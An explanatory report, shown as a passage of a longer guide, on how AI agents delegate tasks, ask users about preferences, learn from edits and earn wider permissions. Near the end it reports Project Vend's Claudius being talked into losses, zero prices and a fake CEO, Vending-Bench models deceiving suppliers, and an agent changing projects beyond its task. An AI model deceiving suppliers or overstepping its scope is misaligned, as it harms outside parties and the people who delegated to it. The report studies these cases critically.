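The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol is a standard for delegating work from one agent to another. Suppose the purchasing agent asks a haulier's agent to collect the oak, and the haulier's agent needs to know whether the workshop has a forklift. The haulier's agent marks the task "input required". Under the A2A specification, the purchasing agent can learn of this by checking periodically, keeping a connection open or receiving a notification. The purchasing agent then replies with the same task ID, and the work continues.

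*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) advises that software receiving these notifications should expect duplicates. The protocol also makes it optional for an agent to detect a message that arrives twice. The designer has to handle both cases, or the haulier might send two lorries.

A2A has a separate state, "authorization required", for tasks that need permission. If several agents have passed a job along, each can pause its own task until the request reaches a person. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that A2A doesn't define what the approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. Agents must not assume that it covers later messages on the same task unless the designer, the credential's issuer or a protocol extension provides for this.

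An A2A task that has finished, failed or been cancelled accepts no more messages. If the haulier's agent ends the booking task on Sunday, the manager's answer on Monday can't resume it, and the purchasing agent has to start a new task.

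## Asking people what they want

An answer helps an agent only if it leads to a better decision. Suppose a user writes, "Book me a sensible flight to London on Tuesday," and the agent finds two. Flight A costs $300 and takes 10 hours, while Flight B costs $450 and takes 7. Someone who values an hour of their time at $20 should take A, and someone who values it at $100 should take B, but both could have written the same instruction.

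Longer instructions help only partly, because people leave out what seems obvious to them and can't foresee every case. They can also misdescribe what they want. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) describes a participant who wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu".

### Ways of asking

The format of a question affects both what the agent learns and how much work the person has to do.

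| Format | Example | What it reveals | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What matters to you on this trip?" | Wishes the agent hadn't thought of | Effort to answer, and the reply may be vague |
| Pairwise choice | "$300 and 10 hours, or $450 and 7?" | One trade-off | Little time, but each answer reveals little |
| Example case | "Would you take a night flight with a 50-minute connection?" | Where a limit lies, including in unusual cases | Little time, but the agent has to generalise from single cases |
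| Ranking | "Put these four flights in order" | Six pairwise comparisons at once | The person has to study all four |
| Plan review | "Here is the whole itinerary. Shall I book it?" | How preferences combine, and objections nobody asked about | The agent has to plan first, and a "no" may not explain what is wrong |

Li and colleagues ran an early test of letting a language model interview its user. GPT-4 asked some of the 388 participants open questions, asked others yes/no questions, and gave others invented cases to judge. Another group wrote a paragraph about their preferences. Each person used one method for up to five minutes. GPT-4 then predicted each person's decisions on new cases, such as which articles they would read or which email addresses a website should accept.

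The interviews led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the measure also rewarded learning quickly. Yes/no questions did better than paragraphs on every subject, though not always by a statistically significant margin. People generally found yes/no questions and example cases less demanding than writing. The study had only 20 to 30 people for each method and subject and used a model from 2023, so it is better evidence about what people find easy than about how well current models interview.

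People reviewing a plan can reject it without telling the agent how to fix it. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had 19 people play the user of a planning agent and gave them notes on facts the agent lacked. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. Often they just said the plan was wrong. A review screen can reduce this problem by asking which part is wrong and why.

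### What a question is worth

A question's value is the expected gain from a better decision minus the cost of asking. When the agent is trying to keep a cost low, this becomes:

value of a question = expected cost of the best choice now − expected cost of the best choice after the answer − cost of asking

Each flight's total cost is its fare plus its hours multiplied by the value of an hour. Suppose the agent considers $20 and $100 an hour equally likely.

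| Flight | If an hour is worth $20 | If an hour is worth $100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500 | $1,300 | $900 |
| B | $590 | $1,150 | $870 |

If the agent doesn't ask, it should book B, at an expected total cost of $870. If it could ask and get a perfect answer, it would book A in the first case and B in the second, for an average of $825. The question is therefore worth up to $45. Asking still saves $35 on average if the interruption costs the delegator $10, but if it costs $50, the agent should book B without asking.

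Real answers are less reliable. Suppose they are right 80% of the time. After hearing "$20", the agent should book A, at an expected cost of 0.8 × $500 + 0.2 × $1,300 = $660. After hearing "$100", it should book B, at an expected cost of 0.2 × $590 + 0.8 × $1,150 = $1,038. The two answers are equally likely, so the average is $849 and the question is worth $21 before the cost of asking. If answers were right less than 62.5% of the time, the agent should book B regardless of the answer, so the question would be worth nothing.

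### Learning from a choice

Few people can say what an hour of their time is worth, but most can choose between two flights. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, describes how such choices relate to preferences. In a common modern form, it gives the probability that a person picks A over B as:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u_A − u_B)))

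Here u_A and u_B are how much each option is worth to the person, and β is how consistently they choose the better one. If β is zero, they choose at random. For the flights, let u be the negative of the total cost and let β be 0.01 per dollar. If one flight's total cost is $100 lower, the person is then about 2.7 times as likely to choose it as the other.

If an hour is worth $20, A is better by $90, and the delegator picks it with probability 0.71. If an hour is worth $100, A is worse by $150, and the probability is 0.18. Bayes' rule then turns the choice into an updated belief about v, the value of an hour:

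P(v given the choice) = P(choice given v) × P(v) / sum of the same product over all possible values

If the delegator picks A, the probability that an hour is worth $20 rises from 0.50 to 0.71 × 0.5 / (0.71 × 0.5 + 0.18 × 0.5), or about 0.80. If they pick B, the probability that an hour is worth $100 rises to 0.74. On average, knowing their choice improves the booking by about $18.

The agent can learn more by asking a different question, such as whether the delegator would pay $500 to save ten hours. Someone who values an hour at $20 would refuse 95% of the time, and someone who values it at $100 would refuse less than 1% of the time. By the same calculation, this question is worth about $42, because the two kinds of traveller have clear and opposite preferences. But the calculation assumes that people answer a hypothetical question as carefully as a real one, which they may not.

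Many preferences can't be reduced to one number. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) represent the agent's belief about them in words instead. A language model proposes a few descriptions of what the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation. It revises both the descriptions and the scores after every reply. This only approximates Bayes' rule, and the true preference might not be among the descriptions.

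### Choosing the next question

An agent with several possible questions can choose the one with the highest decision value, as calculated above. It can also choose the one that should reduce its uncertainty most. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

information gained = H before the question − average H after the answer

The two methods can disagree about which question to ask first. If an hour has two equally likely values, a perfect answer about it removes 1 bit of entropy. Suppose the agent also has to pick one of four equally likely meals, and the right meal is worth $8 to the delegator. A perfect answer about the meal removes 2 bits, so an agent going by information would ask about the meal first. But a guess would be right a quarter of the time, so the answer is worth only $6, compared with $45 for the question about time.

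Tang and colleagues give a similar case from a factory that blends sweets. An agent that doesn't know the current price of glucose syrup would expect a profit of $3,250 when the true maximum is $2,800. Learning the price would lower the agent's estimate but wouldn't change the best blend, so the agent has no reason to ask. The price of maltose is worth asking about because it does change the best blend.

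In tests by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues on ambiguous questions, two methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty were nearly as accurate as a method based on decision value, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, the decision-value method satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many.

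The decision-value method also produced fewer questions when users could correct an answer afterwards, since a correction can replace a question. By the same reasoning, an agent should ask more questions before booking a non-refundable flight than before drafting an itinerary.

A question's decision value can only be measured against a particular decision. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) points out that this measure doesn't directly cover interviews where no particular decision is planned. If an agent is learning about a delegator before a year of varied trips, information gained may be the more practical guide to what to ask.

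An agent can also miss useful questions if it looks only one question ahead. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, an agent plans shared rides for two vehicles. A 25-minute limit on each ride doesn't change the best plan based on the written records alone, but it does once the agent learns the day's other restrictions. An agent that valued each question separately at the start would see no reason to ask about the limit.

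Current models choose their questions rather poorly. Tang and colleagues built 43 planning tasks with hidden facts and used optimisation software to calculate which facts changed the best plan. They paired many of these with similar facts that didn't change it. In the ride-sharing task, for example, one vehicle's early return changes the best plan but the other's doesn't. Three of the four models learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the similar facts that didn't. The fourth, GLM-5.3 Flash, asked almost no questions.

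Asking more questions did not solve this. On one set of large problems, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. Across all the tasks, 58% to 98% of the models' first plans were unworkable, compared with 5% to 28% when they had every fact from the start. The benchmark is stricter than most workplaces, because the simulated user answers only questions about specific things. If asked "Is there anything else I should know?", a helpful colleague would probably mention the vehicle that has to be back early.

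### Two methods that put a value on questions

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model do all the calculations for deciding whether to ask the user a question, and which one. The model assigns probabilities to what the user might want and predicts the user's reply to each of several multiple-choice questions. It then re-estimates those probabilities for each possible reply. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if none is worth asking.

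The tests of the method covered guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease from a patient's messages, predicting which of three flights a user would prefer, and shopping from a vague request. A correct diagnosis counted ten times as much as a correct animal guess, so the agent had more reason to ask questions before diagnosing. The main comparison methods either asked a fixed number of questions or kept asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold.

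The table shows scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash on animals and diseases together, after subtracting the cost of the questions.

| Cost per question | Best rival | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

Dong and colleagues emphasise the gain of 1.36 when each question carried a penalty of 0.05, but the method did worse than the best rival at the two highest penalties. At 0.20, the best rival asked nothing and scored zero, so the method was asking questions that helped less than they reduced its score. It probably overestimated how much the answers would help, and the model's probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals. However, the comparison favoured the rivals, because the researchers chose the best one at each penalty from many settings, while a firm with a new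 task would have to guess which setting to use.

*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that chooses its questions based on the fields it must fill in to call a tool. Suppose an order for hinges is missing the finish, which has three options, and the delivery speed, which has two. If all combinations are equally likely, a guess is right with probability 1/6. Learning the finish raises this to 1/2, a gain of 1/3, while learning the speed raises it to 1/3, a gain of 1/6, so the agent asks about the finish first. Each question's score is its gain minus a penalty if the agent has already asked about that field. The agent stops asking when the best remaining score is small.

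This is easy to compute, but it counts every wrong field as equally bad. If the manager doesn't care about the finish but a late delivery would stop the workshop, the agent should ask about delivery speed. A firm could fix this by weighting each field by how bad it would be to get it wrong.

Suri and colleagues compared their agent with four others on tasks such as editing documents and booking travel. These are the results with GPT-4o on requests that had details missing:

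| Method | Correct tool calls | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent that can ask | 42.9% | 2.68 |
| Chooses questions by information gained | 45.6% | 3.42 |
| Reasons about ambiguity first | 54.3% | 2.07 |
| Sees the tools' fields in its prompt | 55.7% | 2.56 |
| Structured uncertainty | 59.7% | 1.39 |

The paper's headline gain of 7% to 39% is relative and equals about 4 to 17 percentage points. Just showing the agent the tools' fields produced most of the accuracy gain, so the clearer benefit of the scoring is that the agent asked about half as many questions. It still asked 1.08 questions per task when the request was already complete, which would annoy a busy person who had delegated the task.

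### Training agents to ask and to adapt

The same scores can guide training. Suri and colleagues gave the agent less reward for a correct tool call when it had little reason to be certain, and less for a question when it was already fairly certain. A small model's accuracy at choosing whether to ask, act, decline or answer directly rose from 36.5% to 65.2%. A model more than twice as large reached 45.1% with ordinary rewards. These figures come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run may do less well.

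A trained agent also has to ask questions in a way that suits the user. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) created simulated users with 20 different preferences about how an agent should interact with them, such as asking questions only at the start. They summed rewards for completing the task, asking questions that are easy to answer, and respecting the user's preference. The agent lost 0.1 for a question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for one that required the user to do research.

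The table shows the scores, out of 100, for finding which parts of a program need changing after a vague request.

| Training | Task | Low effort for the user | Follows preferences when asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Task reward only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| All three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Training for the task alone made the agent worse at following preferences. Adding the other two rewards corrected this and barely lowered the task score. The agent also learned to ask much more often when a request was vague, but it seldom asked when the request was precise.

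Sun and colleagues then had 33 people with programming experience work with the agents on real software problems. They gave the trained agent an overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the untrained version and 3.79 for GPT-5. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, and people considered the number about right in 79%. Some people complained of generic questions. The trained agent also asked more questions that took a lot of effort to answer than the other two, although such questions had stayed rare in training. Evidently, the simulated users' responses had not reliably shown which questions real people find easy.

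*From Correctness to Preference* (2026) also separates the reward for good work from the reward for suiting a particular user. It adjusts for differences in how users score, so that a generous user's ratings don't have an outsized influence on training.

### Preferences that form during the conversation

All these methods assume that the delegator already has a preference for the agent to discover. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that people often construct their preferences during a conversation, especially on subjects they know little about. Someone who has never had a 50-minute layover may have no view on one until the agent explains the chance of missing the connection. An agent that only asks questions gets unreliable answers in such cases, so it should first explain the option or show an example. This makes the agent more useful but also gives it more influence over what the person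 ends up wanting.

Li and colleagues checked whether talking to the model influenced people's judgments and found no sign that it did. People who had talked to the model judged the test cases much like people who had written a paragraph. However, the comparison was between groups, so it would miss changes in individuals that cancelled out. The interviews also lasted only five minutes, much less than months of working with an agent.

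Preferences also depend on the situation. *PrefDisco* (2025) gives the example of a person who usually likes technical detail but wants plain language during their own medical emergency. A delegator may value an hour of travel time at $100 before a client meeting and $20 on the way home. The agent should therefore ask about the current trip and be careful about applying the answer to the next one.

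Wording can change people's answers even when the options are identical. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 people. When the safe option was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when it was described as letting 400 die.

The flight question has the same problem. An agent could ask, "Would you pay $150 to arrive three hours sooner?" or "Would you accept three more hours to save $150?" Someone reluctant to give up what they already seem to have might say no to both. The first "no" implies that an hour is worth less than $50 to them, and the second implies that it is worth more. An agent that asked only one of these questions would raise or lower its estimate of what their time is worth depending on the wording.

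Showing both flights side by side, with neither as the default, is a better way to ask. For an expensive decision, the agent can also ask twice, with each option as the default once. If the answers conflict, the agent should lower β, because the choice reveals less about the person's preference than it seemed to.

### What simulated users get wrong

Most results on choosing questions come from simulated users, which cost little to run and can answer the same question thousands of times. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on a standard test of customer-service agents. The simulated users made the agents look more successful than they were, and gave positive feedback where people expressed dissatisfaction. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites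 earlier work with a similar finding about estimates of agents' performance.

The bias doesn't always favour the agent. Tang and colleagues ran the same agent on 22 tasks with real people and with an ordinary simulated user.

| Measure | Real people | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| First plan unworkable | 32.9% | 48.5% |
| Replies to a wrong plan that left out the correcting fact | 43% | 7% |
| Final plan unworkable | 7.6% | 6.1% |

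The simulated user made the agent look worse at the start and slightly better at the end than human users did. Tang and colleagues then built a second simulator that copied how often people withheld facts and how briefly they replied, which roughly halved the overall difference from human replies. But it copied 19 volunteers reading from notes, and a manager with a workshop to run may answer differently from them.

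With either simulator, agents planned far better when they had all the facts at the start than when they had to ask, so that finding seems fairly reliable. The exact question counts and success rates are less reliable. A firm can check them with little effort by having the agent predict a manager's choice on 20 past orders, before and after it asks its questions, and counting how many more it gets right.

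## Learning from corrections and remembering preferences

Even well-chosen questions take up the delegator's time, but the agent can also learn preferences without asking. The furniture maker's manager reveals them during ordinary work, for example by correcting an email or refusing an order.

| Signal | Example | What it suggests | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | The manager cuts an email to a supplier from 140 words to 40 | The manager prefers short emails | Whether this applies to other suppliers |
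| Rejection | The manager refuses a timber order | Something about the order is wrong | Whether it is the price, the quantity, the supplier or the timing |
| Interruption | The manager halts the agent after three varnish orders | The agent has gone too far | Which order was the first mistake |
| Choice among drafts | The manager picks the second of three delivery schedules | It is better than the other two | Whether it is actually good |

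An edit is usually the most informative correction, because it shows both what the agent produced and what the manager wanted instead. Software can combine edits with other signals, such as rejections. *Promptile* (2026) describes a tool that suggests pieces of a user's earlier prompts for reuse. If the user often rejects a piece in one situation, the tool ranks it lower in similar ones. If the user keeps rewriting a piece, the tool saves the new version.

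### From an edit to a stored preference

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, introduced a method called CIPHER, which later researchers have used as a point of comparison. If the purchasing agent used it to write to suppliers, it would work like this:

1. The agent has to complain to a timber supplier about a late delivery. The system converts the task into a list of numbers, designed so that similar tasks get similar lists, and finds the five most similar past tasks.
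2. Each past task has a preference stored with it in words. A language model merges the five into one description, such as "friendly and detailed".
3. The agent writes a draft with this description in its prompt.
4. The manager deletes the greeting and moves the order number to the first line. The system counts the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the manager inserted, deleted or replaced.
5. If the count is above a set limit, the language model compares the two versions and writes down a preference that would explain the changes, such as "short and direct, order number first". Otherwise, the system keeps the description from step 2.
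6. The system stores the preference with the list of numbers for this task, so that the next complaint to a supplier is likely to retrieve it.

The language model itself doesn't change, so the method is cheap, and the manager can read and correct what it has stored.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 summaries and 200 emails. GPT-4 played a user with a different hidden preference for each kind of document, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles and a children's story for news. The table shows how many tokens the user changed in total.

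| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference, learned from early edits and used for everything | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One preference, updated after every edit | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Agent given the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER cut editing by about a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. For summaries, applying a single preference to everything was worse than learning nothing, which is a good reason to store each preference with its context.

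However, fewer edits don't prove that the system understood the user. The version with the fewest email edits matched the right hidden preference only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Later methods and tests with people

People who edit a draft tend to keep much of it, so the result still partly reflects the agent's style. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing the agent's text with one that the user wrote independently. Its method, PROSE, repeatedly revises its description of the user's preferences and writes a new text until the two texts match, the description stops changing or PROSE reaches a limit. It then splits the description into parts, such as "use emojis", and removes any part that the user's earlier writing doesn't support well enough.

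PROSE scored 33% higher than CIPHER on how well its texts matched the hidden preferences. Adding samples of the user's writing to the prompt raised the gain over CIPHER to 47%, but this was at most 9% better than using the samples alone. Samples alone therefore probably work about as well as PROSE alone, and the main advantage of a written description of preferences may be that a person can check it.

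GPT-4o played the user in those tests, and results with real people are weaker. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested two simple learning methods. With simulated users, both did better than no learning after a single summary. With 30 real people, who each worked through ten summaries, the only method that improved was a list of preferences that the model updated after every edit. Gröner and Chiou hesitate to call even this method better, because the eight people who used it showed signs of fatigue in their responses. All eight seem to have just cut sentences, with little or no rewording.

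The stored preferences were also too vague. In one case the model correctly noted that the user had "shortened the summary significantly", but it recorded no lengths, and later summaries didn't get shorter. A target such as "under 90 words" would probably have helped more.

### What a correction can change

Suppose the manager changes an order from standard to express delivery. The system can apply the correction to this order, save it in the manager's preference profile (the stored preferences that the agent consults in later work), or use it to train the model.

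| What the correction changes | Who is affected | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| The current task | Anyone who depends on this order | Change the order back, if the supplier hasn't shipped it |
| The preference profile | Everyone whose later work uses the profile | Edit or delete the entry, then check the work done while it applied |
| The model | Everyone who uses the trained version | Return to an earlier version, or train again without the correction |

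The agent should nearly always apply a correction to the current task, but update the profile only if the correction is likely to apply again. Training a model on the correction needs a stronger reason, because training can affect people who never saw the correction, and the effect can't simply be deleted.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can learn from a user's edit in several ways. It can learn to imitate the edited text, to prefer that text to the draft, or to write drafts that need fewer changes. If a manager corrects only the worst sentence of an email, the edited email may be a poor example to imitate, but it is still better than the draft.

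Because no method is best for every user, Misra and colleagues train several versions of the model and choose among them as new edits arrive. For each task, the system picks the version with the lowest value of:

average edit cost − α√(ln t / N)

Here t is the number of tasks so far, N is how often the system has used that version, and α controls how strongly the system favours versions it has seldom tried. With simulated users, this method worked better than any single way of learning from edits.

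The training data can come from one person or from many. Gao and colleagues chose not to train a separate model for each user because doing so is expensive and further training can undo the safety properties that developers tested before release. A small firm usually can't train the model it rents, but it should check whether the provider is allowed to train on the firm's corrections.

### Preferences that change over months

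Suppose the agent tracks how often the manager pays extra for fast delivery. It can let older choices fade by updating its estimate after each new one:

new estimate = γ × old estimate + (1 − γ) × latest choice

The latest choice counts as 1 if it was fast delivery and 0 if it was cheap delivery. The forgetting factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a choice made k choices ago has γᵏ times the weight of the latest one. The sum of these weights, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), is the effective memory. When γ is 0.95, the effective memory is 20 choices. The latest 20 choices carry about 64% of the weight, and older choices share the rest.

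Suppose the manager makes five such choices a week and has so far picked fast delivery 20% of the time. In the week before a trade fair, the manager picks it all five times. The agent makes fast delivery its default if the estimate rises above 50%.

| γ | Effective memory | Estimate after the unusual week | Choices needed to adapt if the change is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 choices | 74% | 3 |
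| 0.95 | 20 choices | 38% | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 choices | 24% | 47 |

With a memory of five choices, the agent overreacts to the trade fair, though two ordinary choices afterwards would correct it. With a memory of 100, it hardly reacts to the fair but takes more than nine weeks to adapt to a lasting change. A memory of 20 is a reasonable compromise here. But for timber that the manager buys twice a month, 20 choices cover ten months, so rarer decisions need a shorter memory.

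The agent could also keep both a short and a long memory and check with the manager when their estimates conflict. After the unusual week, estimates of 74% and 24% would be a good reason to ask whether the manager's policy has changed. If the manager writes "always use fast delivery from now on", the agent shouldn't wait for ten more choices before doing so. Firm limits, such as the €2,000 approval rule, shouldn't be stored in a memory that fades.

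### A test of outdated memories

In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when stored preferences become outdated. Their agent keeps short notes about each user. Before acting, it looks for a relevant note and asks a question if the request is still unclear. If the user corrects it afterwards, it rewrites the most similar note or adds a new one.

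The researchers simulated 40 users for household tasks, such as fetching a favourite drink, and 20 for online shopping. The agent learned each user's preferences and then took a test without feedback. The researchers changed the preferences, let the agent learn again and gave it a second test. The table shows the share of tasks the agent got right.

| Agent | Household, first test | Household, after the change | Shopping, first test | Shopping, after the change |
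|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Learns only by asking before it acts | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Learns only from corrections afterwards | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Learns from both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the agent that learned only by asking did worse after preferences changed than an agent with no memory. Once it had a confident note about a preference, it stopped asking, so it kept acting on the old preference. Its shopping score rose, though, so outdated notes don't always do this much damage.

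An agent that used both questions and corrections scored at most 3.4 percentage points higher than one that used corrections alone. These scores understate the benefit of asking because they leave out the mistakes that questions prevented while the agent was still learning.

Liang and colleagues also prove that if requests are otherwise clear, an agent that updates its notes after the first error makes at most one mistake each time a preference changes. The proof assumes that the correction reveals the right action, but people's replies in Tang and colleagues' study often didn't. Preferences in Liang and colleagues' test also changed all at once, so the test is weaker evidence about tastes that shift gradually over months.

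### Exceptions and silence

If the manager pays for express delivery of the hinges because of the trade fair, an agent might wrongly store "prefers express delivery". Recording the circumstances helps prevent this. *DoubleAgents* (2025), a system that plans and writes outreach emails, stores each edit with the stage of the work at which the user made it. When the user edits an email, the system learns from changes of style, such as replacing "Best regards" with "Thanks", and ignores changes of content, such as a corrected date.

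PROSE's check against earlier writing would also catch many exceptions, but it could remove a new preference too, since older samples won't support either. It is safer to store an unusual correction provisionally, with an expiry date, and make it permanent only if the manager repeats or confirms it. Even a confirmed preference for express delivery does not give the agent permission to place an order that needs approval.

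Silence is harder to interpret than a correction. CIPHER treats a draft with few or no edits as confirmation of the preference used to write it. But Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues point out that a user may accept a draft that meets only 65% of their preferences, and a busy manager may not have read it at all.

With the short description, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved about 92% of legitimate requests and 55% of unsafe ones. If the manager is equally careful, a single approval would raise the probability that a stored preference is right from 50% to only 63%. Ten independent approvals would raise it above 99%, but approvals aren't independent if the manager has stopped reading. The agent should therefore treat an unedited draft as weak evidence that the preference is right, and as no evidence if nobody opened the draft.

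### Whose requests should count

Besides the manager, joiners and suppliers give the purchasing agent feedback, and their interests can differ from the firm's. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Most requests to the agent, called Claudius, came from customers, who wanted lower prices. The shop lost money, and staff persuaded Claudius to sell them tungsten cubes at a loss.

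Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (December 2025) reports that the shop did much better with newer models and better tools. Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to manage Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it denied, tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses. Making Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them worked better than adding a manager.

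One person could still change what everyone received. Staff got Claudius to end all its messages with a particular emoji or sign-off. During a vote on a name for the manager agent, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted the same way. Claudius believed this and then announced that an employee named Mihir was the shop's actual CEO.

Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the shop. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that nearly 70 journalists took part and twice persuaded Claudius to cut every price to zero, once with forged notes from a board meeting. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

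A shop should learn from its customers what to stock, but it shouldn't let them set prices or decide who is in charge. The harness can enforce this by checking who sent a message and what that person may change, so that a customer can't gain these powers by telling a convincing story in a chat. In the furniture firm, a joiner's preference for a certain screw could apply to that joiner's jobs, but only the manager could change a rule for the whole workshop.

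Sometimes two people who both have a legitimate say want different things. If the manager wants the cheapest glue and the head of the workshop wants the fastest-drying one, the agent should follow whoever is responsible for that decision, or present both preferences to that person if it isn't clear what they would choose. Averaging the preferences may satisfy neither person, and the latest request shouldn't take priority just because it is the latest.

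### Approval and benefit

Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made them run the shop like a friend who wants to be nice. If developers then trained Claudius on its customers' ratings, it would probably give even more discounts. Training on people's edits can go wrong in a similar way, since an agent can get fewer edits by writing text that tired people leave alone. A better score for the purchasing agent would also include what the manager learns later, such as whether the hinges arrived on time and fitted.

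An agent's score has to account for how it treats people outside the firm as well as how much profit it makes. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) tested newer models in a simulation where each had $500, a vending machine and a year to make as much money as possible. GPT-6 Sol did best, with an average of $14,428, but all three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for.

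### Inspecting, correcting and deleting a profile

People can improve a profile if they can read it. *From Weights to Words* (2026) presents a method that infers preferences from a person's choices and describes them in plain language. In two experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and the other with 449 choosing films, participants' edits to these descriptions made predictions of their other choices more accurate. Correcting the profile of an agent that has worked for months would take more effort, so each entry should show where it came from and what it affects:

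| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Preference | Use express delivery for hinges |
| Applies to | Hinge orders for the trade fair |
| Evidence | The manager changed two orders on 8 June |
| Status | Inferred, not confirmed |
| Expires | 30 June |
| Used in | Orders 112 and 118 |

The manager can use the evidence to judge whether the agent drew the right conclusion. If it didn't, the last field shows which orders to check. The system should also keep earlier versions of each entry. Liang and colleagues' agent replaces the old text when it updates a note, so without a backup nobody could restore a preference that a bad update had overwritten.

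If the manager deletes "use express delivery for hinges" but the two edited orders stay in the agent's history, the system may infer the same preference again. It should also delete those edits from the material it learns from, or mark them to be ignored, and remove the preference from any other notes that contain it. The manager can then test the deletion by asking the agent to redraft an old hinge order. If the provider has already trained a model on the edits, deleting them from the profile won't change that model.

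## Widening and narrowing an agent's freedom over time

An agent can still need approval to buy oak even when it knows exactly which oak the manager prefers. Permission usually widens in steps. At first, the manager approves every timber order above €2,000. After some months of good orders, the manager grants a standing permission for a class of future orders. Eventually the manager may stop requiring approval for any timber order, and instead read the activity log and check deliveries afterwards.

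Each step saves the manager time but moves the check later, when mistakes are harder to fix. A standing permission therefore needs narrow terms, such as "oak boards from these two suppliers, up to €3,500 an order and €8,000 a month, until 31 December". Without the monthly cap, several orders could each stay within the €3,500 limit and still add up to too much wood. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer who gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent changed other projects too.

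### When to widen a permission

A manager who approves several requests in a row doesn't necessarily want to grant a standing permission. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time. Software that turned repeated approvals into standing permissions would be relying partly on approvals given out of fatigue.

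Current products make it easy to widen permissions. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed 21 research proposals and five commercial agents, and found that the commercial agents were better than the proposals at letting users change permissions later. But it warns that constant prompts lead people to grant too much.

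Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a more deliberate method. An agent has a separate level of freedom for each skill, and it moves up only if its work needs fewer corrections and a person agrees:

correction rate = outputs a person corrected / all outputs in the window

An agent qualifies for more freedom when its correction rate, the share of its actions that a person corrects, is below a set limit and lower than it was three windows earlier. Suppose each window is 25 timber orders, and the manager corrects 5 orders in the first window, then 3, 2 and 1 in the next three. The rate has fallen from 20% to 4%, so with a limit of 5% the agent qualifies, and the manager can decide whether to promote it. If the rate later rises too far, the system demotes the agent automatically.

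Applied literally, the rule would never promote an agent that needed no corrections from the start, because its correction rate can't fall. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low rate can also mean the reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend planting errors from time to time. Their pilot had a language model score the quality of an agent's answers, so it doesn't show whether the rule promotes agents at the right time.

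### What should narrow it again

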